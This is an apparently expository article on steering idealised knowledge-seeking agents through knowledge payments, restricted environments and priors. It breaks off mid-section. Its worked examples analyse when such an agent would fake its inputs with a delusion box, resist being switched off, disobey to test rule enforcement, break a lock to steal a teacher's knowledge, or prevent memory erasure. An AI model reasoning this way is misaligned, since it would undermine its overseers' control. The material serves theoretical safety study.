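# Controlling knowledge-seeking agents through rewards, restricted environments and priors

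## Knowledge-seeking agents and the means of steering them

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealised artificial agent whose only goal is to learn about its environment. The idea comes from universal artificial intelligence, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how an agent should act if it had unlimited computing power and almost no built-in assumptions about the world. Most agents in that theory maximise reward, a number they receive from the environment as part of their input. A knowledge-seeking agent receives no such number, and its utility is instead what it learns.

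The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proposed the first knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He argued that a reward-maximising agent is not fully autonomous because it depends on a "teacher" to decide what counts as success. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defined the version that most later work builds on.

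The agent's autonomy makes it hard to direct. People usually get an AI to do something by rewarding it, but this agent has no reward input. A controller can still offer it knowledge as an incentive, limit what it can reach, or choose its initial beliefs. How well any of these works depends on how much the agent values a piece of knowledge, which the theory specifies exactly.

### The loop, the mixture and the prior

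At each step the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent's sensors deliver. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it holds a list of hypotheses and assigns a weight to each. Each hypothesis is a complete rule that gives the probability of every percept after every history and action.

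Write ν for a hypothesis, w(ν) for its weight, and ν(e) for the probability that ν assigns to the percept e. The agent's overall prediction, the mixture, averages the hypotheses by their weights:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). The weight doubles if the hypothesis gave the percept twice the probability the mixture did, and drops permanently to zero if the hypothesis gave it zero probability. The weights before the update are called the prior, and the weights after it are called the posterior. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) use this scheme for a family of agents in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

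In the most general setting the list contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, and the agent needs a starting weight for each. The standard choice is the Solomonoff prior,

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on some fixed reference computer. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits with about one in a million. Ray Solomonoff suggested this distribution, as *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* (2010) recounts, as the best assumption for someone who does not know the true prior. Simple worlds get a head start, but no computable world starts at zero, so evidence can still raise any of them.

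Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a reward-maximising agent. It uses the Solomonoff prior, updates by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward under the resulting mixture. A knowledge-seeking agent differs only in its utility function.

No computer could run either agent exactly, so the theorems about them describe an ideal that real systems could only approximate. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a knowledge-seeking policy within any fixed margin of the best is "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has.

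### Three ways to score a percept

Researchers have proposed three utility functions for the agent. In each, e is the percept that has just arrived:

- Square: u(e) = −ξ(e)
- Shannon: u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e)
- KL: u(e) = Σ w(ν|e) · log₂ [ w(ν|e) / w(ν) ]

The square and Shannon agents value percepts they thought improbable. If the mixture gave a percept a probability of 1/8, the square agent scores it −0.125 and the Shannon agent scores it 3 bits. At 1/1,024, the scores are about −0.001 and 10 bits. Both agents prefer the less probable percept, but the square score cannot exceed zero, while the Shannon score has no upper limit. *AIXIjs* (2017) classes both as entropy-seeking agents.

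The KL agent, the information-seeking agent of 2013, is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence in its formula. It values a percept e by its information gain, which is how far e moves the agent's weights, rather than by how improbable e was. The weight of ν after e is written w(ν|e).

In a deterministic world the Shannon and KL scores are equal, because each hypothesis gives a percept a probability of either 0 or 1. Observing a percept rules out the hypotheses that gave it probability 0 and multiplies the weight of each of the others by 1/ξ(e). Substituting this factor into the KL formula gives −log₂ ξ(e), the Shannon score.

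The Shannon and KL agents differ in how they treat randomness. On average, the Shannon score equals the expected information gain plus the noise that the hypotheses predict. If a coin is fair under every hypothesis, the Shannon agent receives 1 bit per toss forever, while the KL agent receives nothing. The Shannon agent, the older of the two, can therefore get stuck observing noise.

Some works define information gain a little differently, as the fall in the entropy of the agent's weights. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

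Ent(w) = Σ w(ν) · log₂ [ 1/w(ν) ]

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes entropy as an observer's uncertainty about an outcome before seeing it. Aslanides and colleagues measure information gain by the fall in entropy, while *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after a percept. The two measures can differ for a single percept, but they have the same expected value, and the agent needs only the expected value to choose an action.

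Suppose an agent is 99% sure a valve is shut, and then gets a reading that is 99 times likelier if the valve is open. Its confidence that the valve is shut drops to 50%, and its entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1. This is a loss of 0.92 bits under the entropy version, but a gain of 2.33 bits under the divergence version. The divergence version seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "learning", because the agent has found out that it knew less than it thought. From here on, "information gain" means the divergence.

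Learning in this sense also differs from being able to predict. An agent that wanted only accurate predictions could walk into a trap, a situation it can never leave and where every action brings the same percept, and it would predict perfectly from then on. The knowledge-seeking agent gives such a move no value, since nothing in the trap would change its weights. Orseau raised the confusion between learning and prediction in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of AI.

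### What one fact is worth

In the simplest case, an agent learns a yes-or-no fact from one conclusive observation. If it initially assigns each answer a probability of 50%, the observation doubles the weight of the true hypothesis, so the agent gains log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information.

At 99% the two answers are worth very different amounts. The expected answer lifts the weight from 0.99 to 1, a gain of log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits. The surprising answer lifts the other hypothesis from 0.01 to 1, a gain of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Weighted by how likely the agent thinks each answer is, the look is worth

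0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits.

| Belief before looking | Gain if confirmed | Gain if overturned | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.0145 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 bits | 9.97 bits | 0.011 bits |

The agent acts on the values in the last column because it has to choose before it knows the answer. If it is 99.9% sure of something, it will investigate almost any open question instead of checking, even though finding out it was wrong would yield nearly 10 bits. It will still check if nothing better is available and checking has no downside, because the value of checking is small but not zero.

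Once the agent has observed a fact with a reliable instrument, observing it again earns no further reward. An unreliable instrument spreads the reward over several readings without increasing the total. If the agent starts at 50% and uses a sensor that is right nine times in ten, with independent errors, the first reading has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, the second 0.21 and the third 0.12. However many readings the agent takes, their expected total never exceeds its initial uncertainty of 1 bit.

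### The supply of knowledge

What holds for one fact holds for everything the agent could learn. Information gains add up in expectation, as Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, showed: the expected gain from a long course of action equals the sum of the expected gains from its steps. Each step's expected gain is also the expected fall in entropy at that step. Add the steps together and the total is the entropy at the start minus the expected entropy at the end. Entropy cannot go below zero, so

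expected total information gain ≤ Ent(w).

An agent whose prior has an entropy of 500 bits can expect to learn at most 500 bits, however long it lives. Cohen and colleagues use this limit to analyse Inq, an agent that usually maximises reward but sometimes explores instead, and does so more often the more it expects to learn. They prove that Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero if its prior has finite entropy, because there is then "only a finite amount of information to gain".

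The ceiling applies to the information the agent expects to gain, according to its own beliefs. The actual gain can be higher if the truth is something the agent thought unlikely. In the 99% example the entropy is 0.08 bits, but the agent gains 6.64 bits if the unlikely answer is true. A step in Cohen and colleagues' proof bounds the gain in such cases by dividing the ceiling by the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Here the bound is 0.08/0.01, or about 8 bits, which is above 6.64. If a controller gives an agent badly mistaken beliefs, the agent may therefore keep learning for much longer than its entropy would suggest, though still not without limit.

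All this assumes that the entropy is finite, but the plain Solomonoff prior has infinite entropy. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (2008) proves this for any such universal distribution over strings, and the same problem arises for environments written as programs. Each long program has a tiny weight, but there are so many of them, and each takes so many bits to identify, that the average number of bits is infinite.

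Orseau and colleagues state that their agent works for any countable class of hypotheses and any prior. They concentrate on the class of all computable stochastic environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's. The agent therefore still works when the prior has infinite entropy, but there is no longer a finite limit on how much it can learn over its lifetime.

Even when the prior has infinite entropy, the expected information gain from a single step is at most the logarithm of the number of possible percepts. A camera with 1,024 possible images therefore yields at most 10 bits per step in expectation. The total gain averaged over all possible environments diverges, but the gain in any one environment is finite. If the true environment has a complexity of 1,000 bits, its weight starts at 2^(−1000) and can double at most 1,000 times before reaching 1.

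Sun and colleagues give a simple example of learning that has no upper limit. A coin has an unknown bias, and at the start every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The expected total gain in knowledge from T tosses grows like log T, so it never stops growing, but going from a thousand tosses to a million only about doubles it. The gain per toss shrinks towards zero, so a source of knowledge can become a weaker incentive even when there is always more to learn from it.

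Cohen and colleagues avoid the infinite case by changing the prior slightly, to weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) with ε any positive number. This makes the entropy finite, a result they credit to the 2013 work on the KL agent. Whether the agent has a finite amount to learn therefore depends on a small choice in its prior. But a finite amount could still be so large, and take so long to learn, that the limit would not help a controller much.

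### Horizon and asymptotic optimality

An agent also needs a rule for comparing knowledge now with knowledge later. The usual rule is to discount future utility, so that utility k steps ahead counts γ^k as much as utility now, with γ somewhat below 1. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the agent having a 1 − γ chance at each step of being forced to leave the environment. A cut-off after which utility no longer counts has a similar effect.

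The horizon is how far ahead the agent effectively looks, so even large discoveries beyond it have little effect on the agent's choices. Leike and Hutter define it as the number of steps needed to cover all but a small fraction of the total discount weight. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps hold 99% of that weight. One bit of knowledge 459 steps away is then worth about 0.01 bits today, which is roughly what the agent would gain from checking a fact it already believes with 99.9% probability.

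Discounting also keeps the agent's total information gain finite in ordinary cases where the prior's entropy is infinite, but not in all such cases. Sun and colleagues constructed an infinite row of slot machines in which machine n has n possible outcomes, and the first pull of it yields about log n of information. If new machines become available fast enough, the discounted total is still infinite. They conclude that the environment's information content, or at least how fast it grows, must be bounded.

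Theorists use asymptotic optimality to define what it means for an agent to learn well. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future utility in the true environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best attainable value goes to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap go to zero on average over time, which allows rare lapses. AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal in general, because it explores too little.

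Knowledge-seeking agents do better by their own measure. Leike and Hutter report that the Shannon and KL agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. *AIXIjs* lists a theorem that the KL agent is also asymptotically optimal in general environments, including noisy ones, where the other two knowledge-seeking agents fail.

Orseau and colleagues also show, more importantly for control, that their information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI learns to predict the results of its usual actions but may stay wrong about everything else. Keeping the information-seeking agent ignorant of something it could find out will therefore not work in the long run.

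Asymptotic optimality is a weak guarantee in one respect, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, however it got there. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent which "commits suicide" on its first step, and receives zero reward ever after, is still asymptotically optimal, since zero is then the best available. Orseau and colleagues prove that the KL agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, but an agent can only avoid traps that it can foresee from its beliefs.

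### Why exploring is all it does

A reward-maximising agent must choose between exploiting, by taking the action that looks best now, and exploring, by trying something else in case it turns out better. Exploring usually means giving up some reward, so AIXI stops early and may settle on a poor habit permanently. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this choice, because its goal is to find things out. As Orseau put it in the MIRI interview, "exploration is exploitation". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attributes these agents' success to having nothing to balance against exploration, so they can devote themselves to it fully.

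A smaller trade-off remains, between learning now and learning later. In Sun and colleagues' equations, the value of an action is its immediate information gain plus the expected value of the position it leaves the agent in. An agent may therefore spend ten steps learning nothing to reach a well-stocked library, provided the library lies within its planning horizon. It can accept short-term losses as readily as an agent that seeks reward.

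A reward-maximising agent that finds the behaviour its controller rewards has reason to keep repeating it, because the hundredth reward is worth as much as the first. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to repeat a behaviour once it has learned what that behaviour reveals. If it ever learned everything within reach, all its actions would have zero value, and its utility function would give it no reason to prefer one over another.

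### Three means of control

For a single action, the expected information gain is

Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ)

where KL(ν‖ξ) measures how far the percepts that ν predicts for that action differ from what the mixture predicts. Cohen and colleagues use this identity, which goes back to the 2013 work, over whole sequences of actions. It also makes plain where an outsider can get a grip. The utility function is fixed, so a controller has to work on the actions open to the agent, on the percepts that follow them, or on the weights.

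A controller can steer a knowledge-seeking agent through its percepts by revealing something the agent doesn't know in exchange for a service. This has an advantage over reward. An agent might fake reward by taking control of its own input, using what theorists call a delusion box, but it can't surprise itself with what it already knows. However, the entropy bound means that the controller has a limited supply of knowledge to reveal, which shrinks with each exchange, and that the agent may find the same knowledge elsewhere without performing the service.

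Restricting the environment limits which actions an agent can take and what those actions can affect, for example by locking a door, removing a network connection or sealing a room. It matters whether the agent physically cannot get past the barrier, whatever it learns, or just hasn't yet discovered a way around it. Once a knowledge-seeking agent has learned all it can inside a room, it also has more to gain from leaving, relative to its other options, than it did at the start.

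Choosing the agent's prior sets the weight it initially gives each hypothesis. Any means of control may lose its influence as the agent learns, but this concern is greatest for the prior, because learning replaces it. Evidence should correct an ordinary bias, but the agent gets evidence only from the actions it takes. A dogmatic prior gives every hypothesis some weight while keeping the agent from ever running the test that would correct it. Theorists have shown that such a prior can keep AIXI from changing its behavior. It is less obvious that one could do the same to an agent whose entire utility comes from running tests.

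## Paying an agent in knowledge

Orseau designed the first knowledge-seeking agent so that it would not need a teacher to give it rewards. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, whose journal version appeared in 2014, places this agent "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction only predicts how an observed sequence will continue. Orseau's agent also acts, as AIXI does, but only to explore. Anyone who wants it to do something else has to become a teacher who gives it facts in exchange.

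The paper's main theorem is that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic worlds for a certain class of horizons. This limits what such a teacher can hope for. If the agent kept obeying a teacher who had nothing left to tell it while an unexplored room lay within its horizon, the gap between what it was learning and what it could be learning would never close, which contradicts the theorem. The agent will therefore eventually stop obeying if it learns nothing in return, although the theorem doesn't establish when.

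Leike and Hutter found that the agent may fail to seek knowledge, even in a deterministic world, unless the designer rescales the mixture's probabilities. These can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave four idealised agents a delusion box to work out which would fake their own inputs.

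At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a short program for the box. The box runs the program on the world's observation and gives the agent the output. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The argument assumes that each agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that a box exists. P(DB) is that confidence.

The reward-maximising agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation, and it can program the box to replace that number with 1. If it does, it gets the full reward whenever the box is real. If it doesn't, it expects its ordinary mean reward r in a world with a box, and at most 1 in a world without one. Its expected reward per step is therefore

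- using the box: at least P(DB)
- leaving it alone: at most P(DB) · r + (1 − P(DB))

Using the box is better once P(DB) > 1/(2 − r). An agent that receives r = 0.5 per step will cheat by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that receives 0.9 by the time it is 91% sure. The controller can raise the threshold by giving more reward, but as long as r is below 1, enough evidence of the box will push the agent's confidence above it. The real threshold is probably lower, because the formula assumes that a world without a box would give the full reward. If such a world gave only r, and the agent lost nothing by trying the box, any suspicion that the box exists would be enough to make the agent try it.

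The goal-seeking agent wants to achieve some observable result once, and halves the value of that result for each step of delay. Suppose three observations are enough to show success, and honest success takes ten steps. Feeding itself three false observations saves seven steps, which makes the result 2⁷ = 128 times as valuable. The agent therefore cheats if it gives the box a probability above 1/128.

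The prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 for every input it predicts correctly. Suppose that worlds containing a box together hold 1/16 of its prior weight, while the true world, which is complicated, holds 2^(−1000). Each wrong prediction rules out about half of the remaining weight. The agent needs roughly 4 mistakes to become convinced that it has a box, but roughly 1,000 to learn the true world. After the first few mistakes, it programs the box to show it predictable inputs and learns nothing more about the world.

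With the same numbers, the knowledge-seeking agent does better by leaving the box alone. Ring and Orseau give this agent the utility −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the worlds consistent with its history, so it aims to rule out as much weight as possible. If it writes its own inputs, it can at best rule out the worlds that have no box, which leaves 1/16 of the weight. Every world with a box predicts exactly the text the agent wrote, so further writing cannot distinguish between these worlds. Real observations could bring ρ(h) down towards 2^(−1000).

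Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", and prove them only where they can. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a variant that already knows which world it is in but scores its history as a learner would. They expect the learning agent to behave similarly. For the later information-seeking agent, the central step follows from Bayes' rule, because a percept that every remaining hypothesis predicts with certainty does not change the hypotheses' weights.

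They also claim only that the agent will not use the box "consistently". This qualification is needed because an agent that is 80% sure it has a working box can learn something by testing it. If the text it writes could not have come from anywhere else, the first test shows whether the box works and is worth at least 0.72 bits, while a second is worth nothing.

In the MIRI interview, Orseau was "not 100% sure", but thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by faking. The 2011 agent is an exception because it values noise, so random strings would satisfy it.

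### Threats and survival

A controller who cannot reward an agent might threaten to switch it off. Ring and Orseau studied what changes when an agent can die, though they did not study threats. They placed the agent's code inside the world, where the world can read and overwrite it. An intact agent therefore risks having its code altered and no longer pursuing its original goal.

The paper compares each agent with a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 for every step at which its code is still the original. A reward-maximising agent with a delusion box already has full reward for as long as it stays intact, so its only remaining task is to protect its code. The paper argues that the best reward-maximising agent and the best survival agent behave identically in a simplified case, where the only alternative code is a "simpleton" program that sets the box to output 0.

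Such an agent may also stop exploring. Ring and Orseau imagine a world where one action deletes the survival agent's program for one step, then restores it. The agent eventually stops trying that action, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless. The prediction-seeking agent is worse off because it has replaced its inputs with its own predictions and cannot see danger coming. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, which it could secure "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment".

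The knowledge-seeking agent does not become a survival agent. It must stay intact to learn, but it learns nothing from doing so, so it must keep taking some risks. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous". Their argument for this case is looser than the others because it uses a stand-in agent that gets 1 for each input it failed to predict.

If a knowledge-seeking agent expects to learn 1 bit per step for as long as it runs, with a discount factor of 0.9, its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 bits. It would accept its own destruction in exchange for a single observation worth more than 10 bits, whereas a survival agent would refuse any such trade. Being switched off would lose the agent those 10 bits, so it has a reason to resist. If its prospects fall to 0.1 bits per step, its future is worth only 1 bit, and a threat to switch it off has a tenth of its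 former force.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, because it pursues the goal its designer gave it without deceiving itself. That is a real merit, but it has little to do with whether people can direct the agent. Direction is in one respect more pressing for this agent, because it is interested in every part of the outside world, whereas an agent absorbed in its delusion box cares about that world only as a source of danger.

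### A teacher with ten bits to spend

The following example uses invented numbers. A teacher knows ten bits that the agent does not know, and offers 2 bits per step for five steps of obedience. Exploring freely would bring the agent 1 bit per step for ever. The agent's discount is 0.9, so its two plans are worth

- obey, then explore: 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) + 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 8.19 + 5.90 ≈ 14.1
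- explore at once: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10

The agent obeys for five steps and then leaves. "For ever" is a simplification, but it makes little difference here because the next 44 steps account for 99% of the discount weight.

Now suppose the teacher's ten bits repeat what the agent would have learned in its first ten steps outside. The agent still collects 8.19 for obeying, but after it leaves, it learns nothing new for ten steps and starts learning again only at the sixteenth step. Obeying is then worth 8.19 + 0.9¹⁵ × 10 ≈ 10.25, barely more than leaving at once, because the teacher has only given the agent the same knowledge a little sooner. If the teacher's information let the agent skip those ten steps, obeying would be worth 14.1 again.

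The agent's patience also matters. The table shows both plans at two discounts. Its last column is for an agent like Ring and Orseau's, which counts only what it will know at one fixed future step, here the twentieth.

| Plan | Value at discount 0.9 | Value at discount 0.99 | Bits learned by step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore at once | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Obey first, for new knowledge | 14.1 | 104.9 | 25 |
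| Obey first, for knowledge also found outside | 10.25 | 95.8 | 15 |

An impatient agent will work for knowledge it could have found by itself, but an agent with a discount above about 0.908 will refuse the offer. An agent with a discount of 0.9 would demand about 1.92 bits per step for such knowledge. If the knowledge is truly new, the discount doesn't affect the decision, and the agent will accept any offer above 1 bit per step because it loses nothing by going outside later.

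The teacher can get more work out of ten new bits by revealing fewer per step. At 1.11 bits per step, the agent works for nine steps. If the teacher withholds all ten bits until the job is done, the agent works for at most seven steps, because it discounts the delayed reward. If the teacher reveals them all in advance, the agent does no work, because it has no reason to stay once it knows them.

### What the payment buys

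In this example, the teacher gets five steps of work without changing what the agent wants. The agent then explores as it would have otherwise, but five steps later. Payment therefore mostly affects the order in which the agent explores. That can still be useful, for instance if the controller needs time to finish a safeguard or wants the agent to study a safe area before a dangerous one.

If a teacher offers too little information, the agent may delay the work rather than refuse it altogether. An agent offered 0.5 bits per step will decline while exploration yields 1 bit per step, but may accept once exploration yields less than 0.5. By then, however, it may have discovered what the teacher was going to tell it.

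The agent may also leave before the teacher runs out of new information. Orseau suggested in the MIRI interview that the information-seeking agent of 2013 would not stay too long with one source, but would explore elsewhere for a while and perhaps return. He was guessing about an agent whose paper was still unfinished, but the guess fits the fact that a single source tends to yield less information over time.

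A controller who wants to keep rewarding an agent with knowledge needs a steady supply of new facts. These can be facts about the world that the agent has not observed, such as the results of experiments or the contents of private records. Mathematical proofs and summaries of its own data are worthless to the ideal agent, because it has unlimited computing power and has already worked out everything that follows from what it has seen. Real systems have limited computing power and might value both. Random strings are easy to produce in unlimited supply, but they are worthless to the agent of Orseau and colleagues.

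The teacher could also reward the agent with a convincing lie, which shifts the agent's beliefs as far as the truth would and so is worth as much to it at the time. This works only while the agent trusts the teacher. If the agent comes to think the teacher is right only three times in four, the answer to a yes-or-no question it considers evenly balanced falls in value from 1 bit to 0.19 bits, and the teacher needs more than five such answers to match the reward that one used to give.

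A less obvious difficulty is that a knowledge-seeking agent can gain information by testing whether the teacher enforces a rule. Suppose each payment is one of four equally likely messages, which makes it worth 2 bits, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the teacher will pay even if it disobeys. Obeying earns the agent 2 bits. Disobeying reveals whether the teacher enforces the rule, which is worth 1 bit, and has a 50% chance of also earning the 2-bit message, so it is worth 2 bits on average too. If the teacher only withholds the message and offers it again later, disobeying once is the better plan, worth 14.4 in the example above against 14.1 for obeying from the start. A reward-maximising agent might also test a rule, but only in the hope of more reward later. A knowledge-seeking agent values the information from the test itself, so the teacher should make it clear beforehand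 that the rule will be enforced.

### Taking the store instead of earning it

The agent can steal knowledge, even though it cannot forge it. Suppose the teacher keeps the ten bits in a locked cabinet, and the agent needs two steps to break in and one more to read everything. If it learns nothing while breaking in, the value of theft is 0.9² × 10 + 0.9³ × 10 ≈ 15.4, which is more than the 14.1 it would get for obeying. If the lock takes three steps to break, the value of theft falls to 13.9 and the agent obeys.

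The margin is small, and the agent may find the lock itself interesting. If it learns half a bit per step about how the lock works, the three-step theft is worth 15.2 and becomes the better plan again. The agent wants to investigate barriers it does not understand. The teacher can use a lock that takes longer to break, or one that the agent already understands.

Encryption gives limited protection against the ideal agent, which has unlimited computing power and can try every key. If it gets hold of an encrypted file much longer than the key, it can usually recover the contents. Real systems have limited computing power, so a good cipher can keep information from them. In either case, payment in knowledge depends on keeping the agent from getting the knowledge on its own, so it is partly a problem of confinement.

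A reward-maximising agent that seizes its reward channel has to hold it for ever, so it has a permanent motive to fend off anyone who might take it back. A knowledge-seeking agent that steals the cabinet's contents has no further use for the cabinet once it has read them. The theft leaves the controller without the means of payment, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent an adversary.

A controller with access to the agent's memory could avoid running out of knowledge to pay with. Orseau mentioned in the MIRI interview that he and Ring had studied worlds that can read and rewrite an agent's memory, and that the agent would generally struggle to notice such changes. If the controller erased the ten bits, the teacher could use them as payment again. This is the only arrangement here in which payment can remain effective, but it requires far more power over the agent than paying it does.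 An agent that foresaw the erasure would also have a reason to prevent it, because it would lose what it had learned.

### Teaching agents that set their own goals

Researchers who build curious robots face a practical version of this problem. An autotelic agent sets its own goals and rewards itself for learning to reach them. It usually seeks skills, such as stacking blocks, whereas the agents discussed so far seek to find out which world they are in. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) write that an agent which decided everything by itself, with no regard for people's needs, "would be useless, perhaps even dangerous", and that nobody could teach it. They settle for a weaker kind of autonomy, in which the agent chooses its own goals but a teacher can influence which goals it represents and how often it selects them.

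The closest thing to an experiment on payment is by Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*. They simulated a robot arm with a single joint that learned to throw a ball to various distances and heights, and to place it at various angles. In each episode the robot could practise alone or ask one of three simulated teachers for a demonstration. It could then copy the teacher's movement or try to get the same result in its own way. It chose mostly according to

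interest = recent progress / cost

Practising alone carried a penalty of 1 and asking a teacher carried a penalty of 2, so asking a teacher had to produce twice as much progress to be equally attractive. The robot made 8,000 movements in all.

The robot made little use of the teacher who was good at throwing, because it quickly learned to throw without help. The other two teachers were experts at placing the ball, which was harder. The robot misread two parameters of one expert's movements, so it seldom copied them. It still tried to reproduce that expert's results as often as the other's, because the results were just as informative. The robot ended up with fewer errors than robots restricted to a single way of learning, and the share of time it spent practising alone rose steadily as its knowledge grew.

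This matches the worked example quite well. The throwing teacher offered what the robot could find elsewhere, and the robot gave it little attention. The placing teachers offered something scarce, and their influence declined as the robot learned it. In *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, Nguyen (2024) generalizes this principle by treating the progress a teacher can bring, weighted by the cost of asking, as a reward for interacting with that teacher. Nguyen also cites evidence that infants attend to adults partly according to whether those adults give them new information.

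However, none of these teachers asked for anything in return. The robot consulted them to learn tasks that its designers had chosen. The experiment shows that the prospect of learning can attract a curious agent to a teacher and that this attraction fades, but not that a teacher can use it to get the agent to do unrelated work.

*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) gave the tutor a more active role. Its agent, GANGSTR, controls a simulated robot arm in front of five blocks, which can form about 70,000 arrangements. The tutor keeps a list of the arrangements GANGSTR has discovered. In a tutored episode, the tutor proposes one at the edge of that list, and if GANGSTR succeeds, it proposes another one block move further on. GANGSTR remembers the pairs of arrangements on which it failed and practises them later by itself.

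Without a tutor, GANGSTR never discovered stacks of four or five blocks. It came across some other arrangements, such as two separate stacks of two, but could not learn to reproduce them reliably. With a tutor in just 0.2% of episodes, it mastered every class of arrangement in the test. Two automatic methods for choosing which goals to practise did not achieve this. When the tutor took part in 20% of episodes, it ran out of new stepping stones about 30% of the way through training, and GANGSTR continued alone. GANGSTR learned more slowly with tutoring in every episode than with a mixture of tutoring and independent practice.

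The tutor's active role ended when it had nothing new left to offer, as we would expect from the theory, but its effect lasted. In Orseau's theory, a teacher mostly changes the order in which the agent explores, because the agent eventually learns whatever is worth learning. GANGSTR would not have found the tallest stacks alone, at least within its training, so a few suggestions permanently changed what it could do. Because real learners have limited abilities and time, a teacher may have a more lasting influence on them than on the ideal agent. The teacher influences the agent's skills, which the agent can then use for its own goals.

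The tutor in this experiment also had an advantage over a teacher who must offer information to get cooperation, because GANGSTR was programmed to accept suggestions. Sigaud and colleagues point out that GANGSTR pursues a suggested goal immediately, and that a more realistic agent would need some way to arbitrate between the tutor's goals and its own. A knowledge-seeking agent already has a way to do this, since it chooses the course of action from which it expects the most information. Programming an agent to accept suggestions is a more dependable way to get cooperation than rewarding it with information, but an agent that defers to a tutor is no longer purely knowledge-seeking.

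A tutor can also guide an agent without asking it to do anything. Sigaud and colleagues describe another agent, IMAGINE, whose simulated tutor only comments on what it has just done, for example "you grasped a red rose". IMAGINE turns the comment into a goal to pursue later, and it recombines familiar phrases to invent goals the tutor never mentioned. The tutor shapes the goals the agent can consider by choosing what to comment on.

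Some designers let a language model choose an agent's goals, assuming it has learned from human writing what people find interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested this assumption in a simple controlled experiment and found that the models chose differently from people. The study warns that such models could steer research away from human objectives as they become part of automated science. A controller who uses a language model to decide what a curious agent should learn next therefore cannot assume that a person would make the same choice.

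## Noise mistaken for knowledge

The entropy-seeking agent of 2011 values random percepts more than almost anything else, because its utility depends only on how improbable a percept was. The information-seeking agent of 2013 places no value on them. A controller could use the earlier agent's flaw to keep it near a source of randomness. How long an agent stays there depends on how its designer defined learning and on which hypotheses the agent considers.

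### One bit of surprise, no information

Take a fair coin, and suppose that all the agent's hypotheses agree that it is fair. The mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does each hypothesis. When the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies every weight by

ν(heads) / ξ(heads) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

and the weights stay exactly as they were. The information gain is 0 bits, while the Shannon score is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. The square agent scores −0.5 per toss, which still beats the −1 it gets from anything it can predict with certainty.

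If a noise source makes all N percepts that the agent's sensors can register equally likely at every step, no other plan can give the agent a higher expected score. The expected Shannon score is at most log₂ N per step, and it reaches that maximum only when all N percepts are equally likely. The square agent's expected score is also highest then, at −1/N. A longer horizon doesn't give either agent a reason to leave, since it would give up the maximum now for, at best, the same maximum later. Even reading an endless library would earn a lower score, because text is partly predictable.

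For the ideal agent, the randomness has to be genuine. An ordinary computer produces "random" numbers by running a fixed rule on a starting value called a seed. An agent with unlimited computing power would work out the rule and the seed, and could then predict every later number. If it already knew the rule and the seed was 128 bits long, it could predict a source emitting 10 bits per step after about 13 steps. Real agents have limited computing power and usually can't do this, so a generator that needs little computation would be random enough for them.

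### A coin with something left to teach

Most random sources are not fully understood at the start. In Sun and colleagues' example of a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, each toss contains some information about the bias and some noise that would remain even if the agent knew the bias exactly. Averaged over the possible biases, the noise comes to 0.721 bits per toss. The rest of the surprise is information gain:

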